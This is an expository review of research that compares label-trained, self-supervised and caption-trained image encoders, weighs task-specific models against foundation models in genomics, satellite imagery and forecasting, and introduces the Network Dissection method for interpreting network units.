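As late as 2019, label-trained encoders clearly won broad comparisons. Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020), in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, found that this had changed. They took 13 public self-supervised encoders and one label-trained encoder, all of them ResNet-50 networks trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, and tested them on 40 tasks. These results show the range:

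| Task | Label-trained | Best self-supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, linear readout, all labels | 44.9% | 58.6% |
| Cars, five classes, 20 labels each | 82.7% | 71.0% |
| Pets, linear readout, all labels | 91.5% | 89.4% |
| Satellite images, five classes, 20 labels each | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Skin lesions, five classes, 20 labels each | 48.8% | 53.8% |
| Surface normals, mean error | 33.5° | 28.8° |
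| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions | 25.6% | 29.8% |

The right-hand column takes the best of 13 encoders on each task, which biases the comparison toward self-supervision. But in the linear tests, DeepCluster-v2 alone beat the label-trained encoder on 10 of 11 datasets, averaging 78.9% against 73.8%. DeepCluster-v2 groups images by their features and learns to predict the groups. The exception was the pets dataset, where many of the breeds are ImageNet classes.

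With 20 labels per class and a nearest-centroid readout, the label-trained encoder won on eight of ten everyday datasets, including cars. The result on cars probably reversed partly because five car models drawn at random often differ in body type, which the ImageNet labels cover, while telling all the models apart requires finer detail. The centroid readout probably also contributed, since it works best when clusters are tight because it can't learn to ignore irrelevant directions as a linear readout can. The label-trained encoder had no few-shot advantage on crop diseases, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays, which look less like ImageNet.

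No self-supervised encoder was best at everything. PCL-v1 came first in segmentation but had the lowest average of all 14 encoders in the linear tests, and DeepCluster-v2 did worse than the label-trained encoder at detecting objects. Ericsson and colleagues also reconstructed photographs from the features. They found more accurate colours in the reconstructions from the label-trained encoder and attributed the difference to the heavy colour distortion in self-supervised training.

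In *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Pipelines* (2021), Kotar, Ilharco and colleagues also varied the pretraining images. They used four contrastive methods and four image collections: ImageNet, photographs of places, frames from videos of human actions, and indoor scenes. They cut the larger collections to 1.3 million images, the size of ImageNet. Every encoder was a frozen ResNet-50, and the 20 test tasks included classification, depth estimation, counting objects and working out how a camera had moved.

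The encoder trained on ImageNet labels came first on three of the 20 tasks: ImageNet itself, a second set of ImageNet test photographs, and pets. On each of the others, a self-supervised encoder did better. This result is not decisive, because Kotar and colleagues compared one label-trained encoder with the best of about 30 self-supervised encoders, which were not all trained on the same images. If all the encoders were equally good and chance decided the order, each would win fewer than one of the 20 tasks on average.

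Their comparison of all the self-supervised encoders with the label-trained one is better evidence. In it, self-supervision helped more on structural tasks, such as estimating depth and counting objects, than on tasks that require naming what is in the image. We would expect this if labels such as "mug" encourage a network to ignore how many mugs there are and how far away they are. The training images also mattered. On each of four tasks chosen to test their effect, the best encoder had trained on images similar to those of the task, and an encoder trained on an equal mixture of all four collections didn't excel at everything.

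### More labelled images

Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023) compared public encoders in *Battle of the Backbones* to find which one an engineer should download. They did more than 1,500 training runs on classification, object detection, segmentation and image retrieval, with both frozen and fine-tuned encoders. To combine the results, they expressed each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that test.

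Label-trained encoders performed best overall in a comparison by Goldblum and colleagues. ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, ranked first, and SwinV2-Base, a transformer that processes images at several scales, ranked second. Both had been trained on ImageNet-21k, which is much larger than the ImageNet set used for most of the self-supervised encoders. Among encoders trained on similar amounts of data, those trained without labels or on captions did better at classification and retrieval, and label-trained encoders kept a clear lead only in detection and segmentation.

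That remaining lead conflicts with the two earlier studies, in which self-supervised encoders did well on tasks that depend on location. Network design may explain the lead, since the label-trained group included ConvNeXt and SwinV2, while most of the self-supervised encoders were older ResNets or plain vision transformers. Among encoders with the same plain transformer design, the self-supervised ones did better than those trained on the smaller set of ImageNet labels but worse than those trained on ImageNet-21k.

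Findings also differ on whether an encoder that does well on one task does well on others. Goldblum and colleagues found that rankings on different tasks usually had a correlation above 0.8. Kotar and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy predicted results on structural tasks poorly, and was sometimes negatively correlated with them. Both findings can be right, because a larger training set or a better network design tends to help on every task, so encoders that differ in these ways will rank similarly across tasks. When encoders have the same design and number of training images, they differ mostly in what information their features keep, and what helps on one task can hurt on another.

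### Similar middles, different ends

Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, compared a label-trained ResNet-50 with one trained by SimCLR, layer by layer. Both learned from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer, they computed a matrix of inner products between the vectors of every pair of images. After centring the matrices *K* and *L* from two layers, they measured their similarity as

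CKA = ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ / (‖*K*‖ ‖*L*‖),

where ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖*K*‖ is the square root of ⟨*K*, *K*⟩. Rotating one network's vectors leaves its matrix unchanged, so two representations that differ only by a rotation score 1.

The middle layers of the two networks were similar, but the last few diverged quickly. In those layers, the label-trained network's representations moved sharply towards the arrangement of the ten classes, while the SimCLR network's became insensitive to its augmentations. Although the SimCLR network never received class labels, a linear probe could recover the classes with increasing accuracy through its layers. The label-trained network, however, did not become insensitive to augmentations, even when Grigg and colleagues tested it on the weaker ones from its own training.

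This asymmetry makes sense if two distorted views of a photograph usually show the same class, because the features that identify the photograph then also help identify its class. Training with class labels, by contrast, can leave differences between views as long as they don't move an image across a class boundary. However, ten classes of small photographs are an easy case, and the SimCLR network had trained for 1,300 passes through the data, compared with 300 for the label-trained network.

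*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) reached a different conclusion about the same pair of methods. It used stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another with a small trainable layer, then checks whether the combination still works. SimCLR and label-trained networks were interchangeable by this test on CIFAR-10, although their CKA similarity was lower than that of two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The results can differ because CKA is sensitive to how much variance each feature has, while the stitching layer can rescale features so that the next layers can use them.

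If the main differences lie in the last layers, fine-tuning should shrink them, as it did in the study by Ericsson and colleagues. The best self-supervised encoder led the label-trained one by an average of 5.2 percentage points with a linear readout, but by only 1.0 after fine-tuning. On aircraft, the label-trained encoder trailed by 11 points with a linear readout but ranked first after fine-tuning.

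### Captions as broad labels

Many widely used image encoders learn from photographs paired with text from the web, rather than from class labels or images alone. CLIP, the best-known method, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. It pushes the vector of a photograph towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The caption serves the same purpose as the second view of a photograph in SimCLR, so training favours image features that help to identify the caption.

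Captions act as a broad kind of label. "A chipped blue mug beside a stack of letters" covers the object's category, colour, condition and surroundings, and no one had to list these properties in advance. But people rarely write down how far away the mug is or exactly where its edges are, so training on captions does little to make an encoder keep that information. Captions also link images to names, so an engineer can classify a photograph without any labelled images by checking whether its vector is closer to the vector for "a photo of a mug" or "a photo of a bowl". An encoder trained on images alone can't do this until someone fits a readout or aligns a text encoder with it.

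Encoders trained with captions used to supply language models with much better visual features than self-supervised encoders did, but they had also learned from far more varied images. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on the same two billion images. They trained CLIP with the images' captions and DINOv2, a self-supervised method, without them, in matching sizes from one to seven billion parameters. They call the self-supervised encoders Web-DINO. To test each encoder, they froze it, connected it to an eight-billion-parameter language model through a small network, and trained the small network and the language model to answer questions about images.

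CLIP's results mostly stopped improving beyond three billion parameters, while Web-DINO's kept improving. At five billion parameters and above, Web-DINO had the higher average score across 16 sets of questions. CLIP still did better on questions about text and charts, but a seven-billion-parameter Web-DINO matched it after training on eight billion images, counting repeats.

For the encoders with two billion parameters, Fan and colleagues also changed which images Web-DINO learned from (accuracies in per cent):

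| Encoder and training images | General | Knowledge | Visual detail and space | Text and charts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 72.2 | 48.8 | 55.0 | 36.1 | 53.0 |
| Web-DINO, all images | 72.8 | 47.1 | 56.4 | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| Web-DINO, images containing text | 73.0 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 33.2 | 53.4 |
| Web-DINO, charts, tables and documents | 70.7 | 47.3 | 56.2 | 40.4 | 53.7 |

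With the full set of images, captions helped most with reading text and slightly lowered scores on questions about visual detail and space. The encoder in the last row was trained on only 1.3% of the images, repeated until it had processed two billion. This raised its score for text and charts by 13.6 points, putting it above CLIP. An encoder can evidently learn to represent writing without captions if enough of its images contain it.

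Captions may still help. The last two rows compare filtered images without captions to unfiltered images with them, and CLIP might have improved on the filtered images too. The filter was a model trained on images and language, so language influenced the choice of images even though the encoder received no captions. Choosing charts because the test includes questions about charts also makes the supposedly task-agnostic training partly task-specific.

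The results also depended on the self-supervised method. A masked autoencoder trained on the same images did better than Web-DINO on questions about text and charts at every size tested, but worse on the other kinds of question. It may have done better on text and charts because reconstructing pixels would reward keeping the fine strokes of letters.

### Label-free encoders at web scale

The strongest result for label-free training comes from *DINOv3* (Siméoni et al., 2025). Its largest encoder has 6.7 billion parameters and learned mainly from 1.7 billion images selected from about 17 billion public Instagram images. The encoder learns to produce similar outputs for different views of the same image and to predict the vectors of hidden patches. Siméoni and colleagues compared it with the strongest public encoders of the time, including SigLIP 2 and PEcore, which learned from captions, and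 AM-RADIO, which learned to imitate several other encoders, among them DINOv2, CLIP and a segmentation model trained on human-labelled regions.

All the encoders in this table were frozen. The first three tests used linear readouts on labelled images, as did depth, while retrieval simply ranked photographs of Oxford landmarks by the similarity of their vectors:

| Encoder | Trained on | ImageNet | Species | Segmentation | Depth error | Retrieval |
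|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images | 88.4 | 89.8 | 55.9 | 0.309 | 60.7 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 87.3 | 86.1 | 49.5 | 0.372 | 58.2 |
| Web-DINO | Images | 85.9 | 74.1 | 42.7 | 0.466 | 31.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and captions | 89.1 | 82.7 | 42.7 | 0.494 | 25.1 |
| PEcore | Images and captions | 89.3 | 87.0 | 38.9 | 0.590 | 32.7 |
| AM-RADIO | Other encoders' outputs | 88.0 | 83.7 | 53.0 | 0.340 | 47.5 |

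On ImageNet, the caption-trained encoders still led by less than one point. Encoders trained on billions of images with class labels had reached 89.5% under a slightly different procedure, so class labels no longer gave much of an advantage even in classification. On ObjectNet, a harder set of images showing everyday objects in unusual positions, DINOv3 scored 79.0%, close to PEcore's 80.2%.

The differences are much larger for segmentation, depth and retrieval. DINOv3 led both caption-trained encoders by more than 13 points in segmentation, where the score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. DINOv2, with only 1.1 billion parameters, also beat them on all three tasks, so DINOv3's size can't fully explain its lead. The pattern fits the content of captions, which may identify a building as a church but seldom include the details that distinguish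 it from other churches.

Further training can recover some of what captions leave out. PEspatial is a version of PEcore trained to imitate a model that outlines objects. Outlines are also labels, but they describe where objects are. This training raised the segmentation score from 38.9 to 49.3 and lowered the depth error from 0.590 to 0.362.

Label-free training doesn't guarantee good results on these tasks. Web-DINO has about as many parameters as DINOv3, yet it only ties with SigLIP 2 on segmentation and falls behind PEcore on Oxford landmarks. But it beats both caption-trained encoders on the other three retrieval datasets (Paris landmarks, artworks and historical street views). DINOv3 and Web-DINO were both trained without labels, yet the gap between them is as large as most of the gaps between encoders trained with captions and those trained without.

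Much of that gap probably comes from the choice of images. Siméoni and colleagues compared different selections from their image pool in shorter training runs. Replacing a raw selection with their final mixture raised accuracy at identifying species from 70.1% to 87.0%, the score for retrieving Paris landmarks from 63.3 to 85.9, and ImageNet accuracy from 84.8% to 87.2%. To build the mixture, they grouped similar images and sampled evenly from the groups, retrieved images resembling those in selected datasets, and added public datasets such as ImageNet without its labels. One training batch in ten contained only ImageNet photographs. As with augmentations, people made these choices with later tasks in mind.

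The rest of the training recipe matters too. During long training runs, classification kept improving while segmentation began to decline after about 200,000 steps, because the vectors of individual patches became more like the vector that summarises the whole image. To prevent this, Siméoni and colleagues added a loss that they call Gram anchoring:

‖*X*_S *X*_Sᵀ − *X*_G *X*_Gᵀ‖².

Each row of *X*_S is the current encoder's vector for one patch, scaled to length 1, and *X*_G holds the corresponding vectors from an earlier version of the encoder. The products contain the similarity of every pair of patches. The loss therefore keeps these similarities close to their earlier values but lets the vectors change in other ways. In the best version, segmentation rose from 50.3 to 55.7, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. Before this loss was added, the encoder was getting better at describing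 the whole image but worse at describing its parts, a trade-off unrelated to labels.

These figures date from August 2025, but DINOv3 is still a standard point of comparison. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of encoders for ultrasound images, included four of the smaller DINOv3 models as strong general-purpose baselines.

### A simulated mouse in a maze

Most of these tests involve describing an image. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested whether features help an animal act. They placed a simulated rodent with a realistic body in a virtual maze, where it earned rewards by collecting blue orbs. Its visual system was the first four layers of AlexNet, a small convolutional network. They froze these layers and trained only the part that chose the movements, using recordings of earlier runs through the maze.

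In a maze task, a visual system trained without labels earned more reward than one trained on ImageNet's categories. Both learned from the same images, but the one without labels used a contrastive method that treats every photograph as its own class. It earned an average reward of 297 over 600 episodes, compared with 262 for the category-trained version, each with a standard error of 6. Its accuracy on ImageNet was only 16%, compared with 36% for the category-trained version, so choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have selected the worse visual system for the maze.

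The standard errors reflect variation between episodes. They don't measure how much the result would change if the visual systems were retrained from new starting weights, so the difference of 35 is less certain than the standard errors suggest.

Changing the images made a larger difference than removing the labels. A contrastive network trained on views of the maze earned 412, while one trained on the maze reward, which acted as a label, did best with 462. But the contrastive network transferred better when Nayebi and colleagues tested both on other tasks, such as recognising objects and textures and estimating an object's position and size.

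### Data, design and tuning

None of these studies changes only the labels. They differ in how close they come:

| Study | Images | Network | Main remaining differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson and colleagues | Same | Same | Augmentations, training length |
| Kotar and colleagues | Same number, partly the same images | Same | Many encoders compared with one |
| Goldblum and colleagues | Matched only in some comparisons | Matched only in some comparisons | Tuning before release |
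| Grigg and colleagues | Same | Same | Augmentations, training length |
| Siméoni and colleagues | Different | Different | Nearly everything except the tests |
| Fan and colleagues | Same in the main comparison | Same | Each method's standard recipe |
| Nayebi and colleagues | Same | Same | Augmentations |

Augmentations are the hardest of these to match because they are part of the training problem for a contrastive method. A label-trained network may keep more colour information because it was trained with milder colour distortion, rather than because of its labels. Nayebi and colleagues checked for such an effect in another part of their study, where they compared networks with recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Contrastive networks predicted the recordings better than category-trained ones, and giving the category-trained networks the contrastive augmentations did not improve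 their predictions. Nayebi and colleagues report no such check for the maze rewards.

Differences in tuning can also create a performance gap between methods. In its original form, SimCLR did clearly worse than VICReg in a nearest-neighbour test, but *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) found that a better-tuned SimCLR could match it. Someone comparing the two published encoders would have attributed the gap to the methods.

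Projectors may account for some of the self-supervised advantage in Ericsson and colleagues' comparison. Many of the self-supervised encoders were trained with a projector, but the label-trained encoder, a standard public ResNet-50, was not. Sariyildiz and colleagues found that a projector also helped their label-trained networks.

Kornblith and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on ImageNet labels, with the standard loss and no projector. With a linear readout, it reached 60.3% on cars, compared with 44.9% for the public label-trained encoder and 58.6% for the best of the 13 self-supervised ones. The two studies may have fitted their readouts differently, but the 15-point gap between the two label-trained encoders is larger than the 14-point gap between the public one and the best self-supervised one. The stronger label-trained encoder still trailed DeepCluster-v2 on food (74.6% to 77.9%)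 and on CIFAR-10 (92.4% to 94.0%).

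## When does a model trained for one task beat general-purpose features?

Most of the label-trained encoders in those comparisons had learned only to classify ImageNet photographs, and researchers then tested them on other tasks. Instead of using general-purpose features, an engineer can train a model only for the task at hand, or at least only on data from that task's domain.

### One task or many at the same size

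In principle, a general-purpose model can't beat a single-task model of the same size at that model's own task. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (McDermott, Pollet and colleagues, 2026) studies models that can handle any task in a given collection without further training. Such a model receives an input and a description of the task, and returns a probability for each possible answer. With no limit on its size, the best such model returns the true probabilities for every task. The best single-task model returns the same probabilities for its own task, so the two perform equally well on it.

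Now suppose there is a limit. Let *F* be the set of models allowed for the single task, such as all networks below a certain size, and let *G* be the set of models that also do acceptably well on the other tasks. The general model has to belong to both sets, so

lowest error in *F* ≤ lowest error in *F* ∩ *G*.

In the example of 64 images that vary in shape, colour and position, suppose an encoder can output only 2 bits. If shape is the only task, the encoder can use both bits for shape, and a readout always names the shape correctly. If the encoder must also serve a colour task, it might use one bit for each, and a readout names the shape correctly only half the time. An encoder with 4 bits could do both tasks perfectly. McDermott and colleagues conclude that any advantage of a general model must come from something other than its best possible accuracy, such as extra capacity, easier learning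 or flexibility.

A general model can also confuse one task with another. If "readmitted to hospital within 7 days" and "readmitted within 30 days" are both given to the model as "predict readmission", it cannot distinguish them, even though a patient who returns on day 20 counts as readmitted only under the second. More training cannot remove this error, and a model trained for only one of the tasks does not make it.

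The argument compares the best possible models, which training may not find. Many networks can fit twenty labelled photographs perfectly, and we can't tell from the labels which of them will do best on new photographs. Pretraining on millions of other images can make a good one easier to find. Pretrained models are also usually much larger than single-task models, so the argument's assumption of equal capacity rarely holds. In practice, what matters is how close single-task training gets to its best possible result with the labels available.

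### Tuned baselines in three fields

*Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) examined this question in genomics, satellite imagery and time series. These fields had more than thirty foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data for reuse on many tasks, but many of the papers on them had compared them only with one another. Xu and colleagues compared them with supervised models trained only on the target task's data.

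For DNA and satellite images, the DASHA procedure starts with a standard convolutional network, which slides small filters along its input. An automated search chooses how many positions each layer's filters cover and how far apart those positions are. A second search chooses the training settings. In genomics, DASHA does this for two standard networks and keeps whichever does better on validation data.

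The forecasting experiments used linear autoregression, a century-old method that predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of past values. A statistical test determined whether to model the values themselves or the changes between them. A criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters determined how many past values to use, usually up to 512. The resulting models, called Auto-AR, had at most 513 parameters. Auto-ARIMA, the standard automated tool, normally considers only about five past values.

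| Field | Measure | Usual supervised baseline | Tuned supervised model | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics, 18 tasks | Average score (higher is better) | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.725 |
| Satellite images, 9 tasks | Average score in per cent (higher is better) | 73.97 | 77.85 | 78.80 |
| Forecasting, 28 tasks | Average error (lower is better) | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.538 |

The tuned supervised models outperformed the pretrained models outright only in genomics, where they had at most 10.5 million parameters and the largest pretrained models had 2.5 billion. Much of the lead came from predicting histone modifications, which are chemical marks on the proteins that DNA winds around. Xu and colleagues took the pretrained models' scores from an earlier publication, so the two groups of models may not have been tuned equally.

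On satellite images, where the researchers fine-tuned every model themselves, three of the eleven pretrained models had a higher average than DASHA. In forecasting, four of the nine pretrained models had a lower error than Auto-AR. The best of them, TTM, has 5 million parameters and had an error about 2% lower than Auto-AR's. The claim in the paper's introduction that tuned autoregression matches or beats every open-source forecaster is therefore slightly overstated.

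The choice of baseline mattered more than pretraining did. The best pretrained satellite model beat the untuned network by 4.8 points, but tuning the network closed 3.9 points of that gap. With only the untuned baseline for comparison, the whole difference would have seemed to come from pretraining. In forecasting, almost all of the gap between Auto-ARIMA and TTM disappears once the linear model can use a longer history.

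### What has changed since 2024

*Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) notes that smaller genomic models trained for one task often outperform the features of models pretrained on raw sequences. It attributes this to the usual pretraining task, predicting missing pieces of DNA from the surrounding sequence, which contains little information about them. The resulting models make unconfident predictions, disagree with one another and make little use of relationships between pieces. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) cites another finding from the same year that models with random starting weights sometimes match or beat their pretrained counterparts on later tasks.

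A different pretraining target may help more than extra sequences. *SPACE* (2025) pretrains a model on genomic profiles, which record measured properties along the DNA, and presents this as more effective than pretraining on sequences alone. This model took the lead on mouse enhancers in Ledneva and colleagues' ten-shot test. *GeneICL* (2026), which works with measurements of gene activity in tissue samples, reports that a model with 4.24 million parameters, pretrained directly on supervised prediction problems, outperformed larger models built specifically for such data on 80 clinical tasks. Both models are meant for many tasks, so their success supports using labels in pretraining rather than training for a single task.

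Pretrained forecasters have become more competitive. In the 2024 comparison, the two that forecast without any training on the target data did worse than even untuned autoregression. *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (2026) says such models are often competitive with ones trained on the target data, but leaves open whether they can match models carefully tuned for a particular domain. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) found that a forecaster's accuracy without further training depended strongly on the domains in its pretraining data. Fine-tuning generally improves these models, most of all at long horizons, according to *Modèles de Fondation et Ajustement* (2025). But on unfamiliar real-world series, Karaouli and colleagues found that fine-tuned models did not consistently beat small dedicated ones by enough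 to justify their larger size.

The satellite result may be the most dated of the three. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned only one encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. It averaged about a point less than their tuned network. DINOv3 appeared the following year, and a general encoder that good might do better.

### Classes, anomalies and forecasts

The pretrained models in Xu and colleagues' study differed in size, design and training data from the supervised models they were compared with. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (Major, Razmadze and Shavit, 2026) kept these fixed and changed only the pretraining. Major and colleagues pretrained an eight-layer transformer on about 680,000 time series with each of seven self-supervised methods, including masked reconstruction, DINO and LeJEPA. They tested each resulting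 model on classification, forecasting and anomaly detection (finding unusual stretches in a series).

The controls differed between the two tests. For fine-tuning, the control was the same network trained from scratch on the target task. For the linear probe, it was a frozen network with random weights, which is a much weaker opponent. The table gives the number of method-dataset pairs in which the pretrained encoder did better than its control:

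| Task | Linear probe against random features | Fine-tuning against training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection, scored by event | 33 of 35 (94%) | 24 of 35 (69%) |
| Classification | 29 of 63 (46%) | 42 of 63 (67%) |
| Forecasting, squared error | 9 of 49 (18%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |

Only the right-hand column compares pretraining with a task-trained model. In that comparison, pretraining usually helped with classification and anomaly detection but almost never with forecasting. The classification results also show that performance with frozen features can be a misleading guide to performance after fine-tuning. Frozen pretrained features did worse than random features more often than not, but fine-tuning from the pretrained weights usually worked better than starting from random weights.

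These percentages are less precise than they look. The 63 classification pairs come from nine datasets, and on each dataset all seven methods were compared with the same control, so one poorly trained control could produce seven wins. A tiny gain also counts as much as a large one. In anomaly detection, the number of wins depends on the scoring rule too. The 33 wins with a linear probe fall to 19 under a rule that counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the model flags a single moment in it.

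The contrast between tasks is too large for these problems to explain, and the type of output is a plausible cause. Recognising a gesture from a motion sensor depends on the general form of the signal, while forecasting depends on its exact values. With a linear probe, LeJEPA was the most accurate method on five of the nine classification datasets but never beat random features at forecasting. Major and colleagues suggest that its SIGReg term separates classes well but discards the continuity over time that a forecast needs. Methods trained to reconstruct or predict the signal did better on such numerical tasks.

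Forecasting also benefited most from pretraining on series from the target domain. With a linear probe, this beat pretraining on the general collection in 34 of 49 pairs and did worse in 11. It beat pretraining on a synthetic collection of 2.5 million series in 42 pairs and did worse in 7. All of these results come from one small transformer, so larger forecasters trained on far more data could behave differently.

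### Training on the target domain without labels

Training on the target domain doesn't have to involve labels. Balestriero and LeCun, whose theorem on equal variance motivates LeJEPA, also tested the method on Galaxy10, a set of about 11,000 training images of galaxies in ten types. They pretrained small networks on these images without the labels and compared them with the small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, which had learned from much larger collections of natural images. The table gives accuracies in per cent for one of their networks, a ResNet-34:

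| Encoder | 1 label per class | 10 labels | 100 labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA on galaxies, frozen | 31.1 | 60.6 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| DINOv3, frozen | 30.2 | 51.5 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 27.7 | 47.7 | 62.5 | 67.6 |
| LeJEPA on galaxies, fine-tuned | 24.3 | 54.0 | 74.9 | 83.3 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned | 24.7 | 44.7 | 69.9 | 81.6 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 21.1 | 36.2 | 60.8 | 78.3 |

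With ten labels per class, the galaxy encoder led DINOv3 by about nine points, whether the networks were frozen or fine-tuned. When they were fine-tuned on all the labels, the lead was under two points, because DINOv3 learned much of what it had lacked during fine-tuning. Network design also mattered. LeViT-128, another small network pretrained on the galaxies, reached only 69.0% when it was frozen and all the labels were used, which was lower than DINOv3.

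The result supports pretraining on data from the target domain, rather than training on labels for the target task. The pretraining never used the galaxy types, so the same encoder could serve other questions about galaxies. Balestriero and LeCun didn't train a network from scratch on the labels alone, so it's unclear whether a purely task-specific model would have done better still. The advantage also doesn't hold for everyday photographs. In a related test, an I-JEPA encoder with 630 million parameters, trained on ImageNet, scored 62.9% on galaxies, against 77.3% for the ResNet-34 trained on galaxy images. On CIFAR-100, whose small photographs resemble ImageNet's, I-JEPA scored 86.9%, against 70.4% for a ResNet-34 pretrained on CIFAR-100 itself.

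*Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025) trained models to predict parts of the DNA sequences from a gene-finding task, without labels, before training them on the task itself. With the same total compute, these models consistently did better than models trained from scratch, but not always better than models pretrained on whole genomes.

### Tasks near and far from the training target

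Tasks that use the same data can also be closely or distantly related. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* measures this by the percentage of people for whom two yes-or-no labels agree, where 50% means the labels are unrelated. In its census data, the encoders were trained on a label for whether a person's income exceeded $50,000. That label agreed with one about earnings for 86.3% of people and with one about weeks worked for 54.5%.

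One of the methods it tests, FARE, sorts people with a decision tree and gives everyone in the same leaf the same representation. The original version splits the tree so that people in a leaf tend to share the training label, while limiting what the leaf reveals about a sensitive attribute such as sex. The task-agnostic version does not use the training label. It groups people whose data are similar, so that a leaf's average approximately reconstructs each member's data. With FARE, reconstruction helped on distant tasks and hurt on close ones.

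Part of the gain may come from larger trees instead of the change in loss. The hyperparameter search allowed the original trees at most 200 leaves and the reconstruction trees up to 12,800, and a tree with more leaves can preserve more distinctions between people. Two other methods gained little from switching to the reconstruction loss and still did badly on some distant tasks.

When the researchers trained FARE directly on each of those distant tasks, though, it achieved a reasonable balance every time. Its advantage over the version trained on the original target generally grew as the tasks became less related. Someone who knows the target and has labels for it therefore has reason to train on it before concluding, from a poor result with features learned for another task, that the task is too hard.

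### What predicts the winner

The amount of labeled data has the most direct effect, since a single-task model learns from labels. With the full training data, Xu and colleagues' tuned supervised network beat all three leading genomic models. When they cut the data for each task to a fifth, two of the three overtook it, and the model that had been the worst of the three did best. In the other two fields, just one pretrained model beat the supervised one.

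In a similar case from single-cell biology, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study that pretrained encoders on more than 20 million cells and fine-tuned them to identify cell types from gene activity. Pretraining improved on supervised training for small or unfamiliar datasets, but not for test cells like those in the training data. However, another study in the review found that logistic regression, a linear method, did as well as two pretrained transformers even with a small training set. Both findings can hold if pretraining helps mainly because a large network would otherwise have to learn everything from a few labels. A simple model has much less to learn. The review also cites studies that disagree on whether fine-tuned transformers beat another simple classifier, so their advantage over simple methods is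 not dependable.

A mismatch between the training data and the target domain can matter as much as the number of labels. In a challenge described in *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026), 16 of 19 pretrained models ranked above a supervised baseline trained on the same out-of-domain data, but only two ranked above one trained on data from the target domain. Pretraining made up for some of the mismatch, but for most models it was less effective than supervised training on target-domain data.

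The type of output affects how much a model can learn from each label. In the same challenge, the best pretrained entry for outlining regions in scans beat the in-domain baseline by 1.75 points, while the best for classifying scans beat it by 10.5. An outline labels every point in a scan, whereas a class is a single label for the whole scan, so a model may need pretraining less for outlining. However, the two tasks use different scoring scales, and choosing the best of many entries inflates both gains.

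Tuning effort can reverse a comparison between a task-specific model and general-purpose features, and the benefits of tuning are partly specific to the task. When Xu and colleagues repeated their search for a network design fifteen times on each of three genomic tasks, the chosen filter sizes and spacings clustered by task. A single pretrained network has to use one design for all of the tasks.

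For a single task, the smaller model often needs less compute. In genomics, fine-tuning most pretrained models took about as long as training the supervised networks, and on satellite images fine-tuning took about twice as long as training. In forecasting, the entire Auto-AR procedure, including tuning, was more than 30 times as fast as fine-tuning a large pretrained model. These figures exclude pretraining, which someone else has usually done. When many tasks use the same inputs, a general-purpose model can need less compute. For example, to answer fifty questions about one collection of photographs, an engineer can run a frozen encoder once per photograph and fit fifty small readouts, instead of tuning, training and running fifty networks.

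## Are task-specific representations easier to interpret?

A classifier's outputs are always readable because each one is the score for a named class. A self-supervised encoder has no such outputs. But to follow how the classifier reached its answer, a person would also have to read the representations below the readout, and the usual classification loss doesn't require their components to match any concept. The number of components that do match one depends on the training target, the network's design and how researchers count matches.

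### Matching units to concepts

Network Dissection is a method for counting the named components in an image network. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced it for convolutional networks, treating each filter as a unit. Each unit outputs an activation map, which is a grid with one number for each position.

The method needs photographs in which people have marked the concepts. Bau and colleagues merged several datasets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. In most of the photographs, every pixel has its own labels.

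To test a unit, they run all the photographs through the network and record the unit's activation maps. They set a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. Because the maps are coarser than the photographs, they enlarge each map to the size of its photograph and highlight the areas above the threshold. They then compare the highlighted area *M* with the area *L* that people labelled with a concept:

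IoU = |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|.

This is intersection over union, the overlap score from the DINOv3 segmentation tests, with pixels counted here across the photographs labelled for that type of concept. Suppose a unit's highlighted areas total 10,000 pixels, the labelled mugs total 12,000, and 2,000 pixels belong to both. The union is then 20,000 pixels, so the score for "mug" is 2,000/20,000, or 0.10.

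A unit counts as a detector if its highest score for any concept is above 0.04, and it is named after that concept. This threshold is low because, when the highlighted area and the concept's area are the same size, a score of 0.04 means that less than 8% of the highlighted area lies on the concept. Bau and colleagues report that using a different threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

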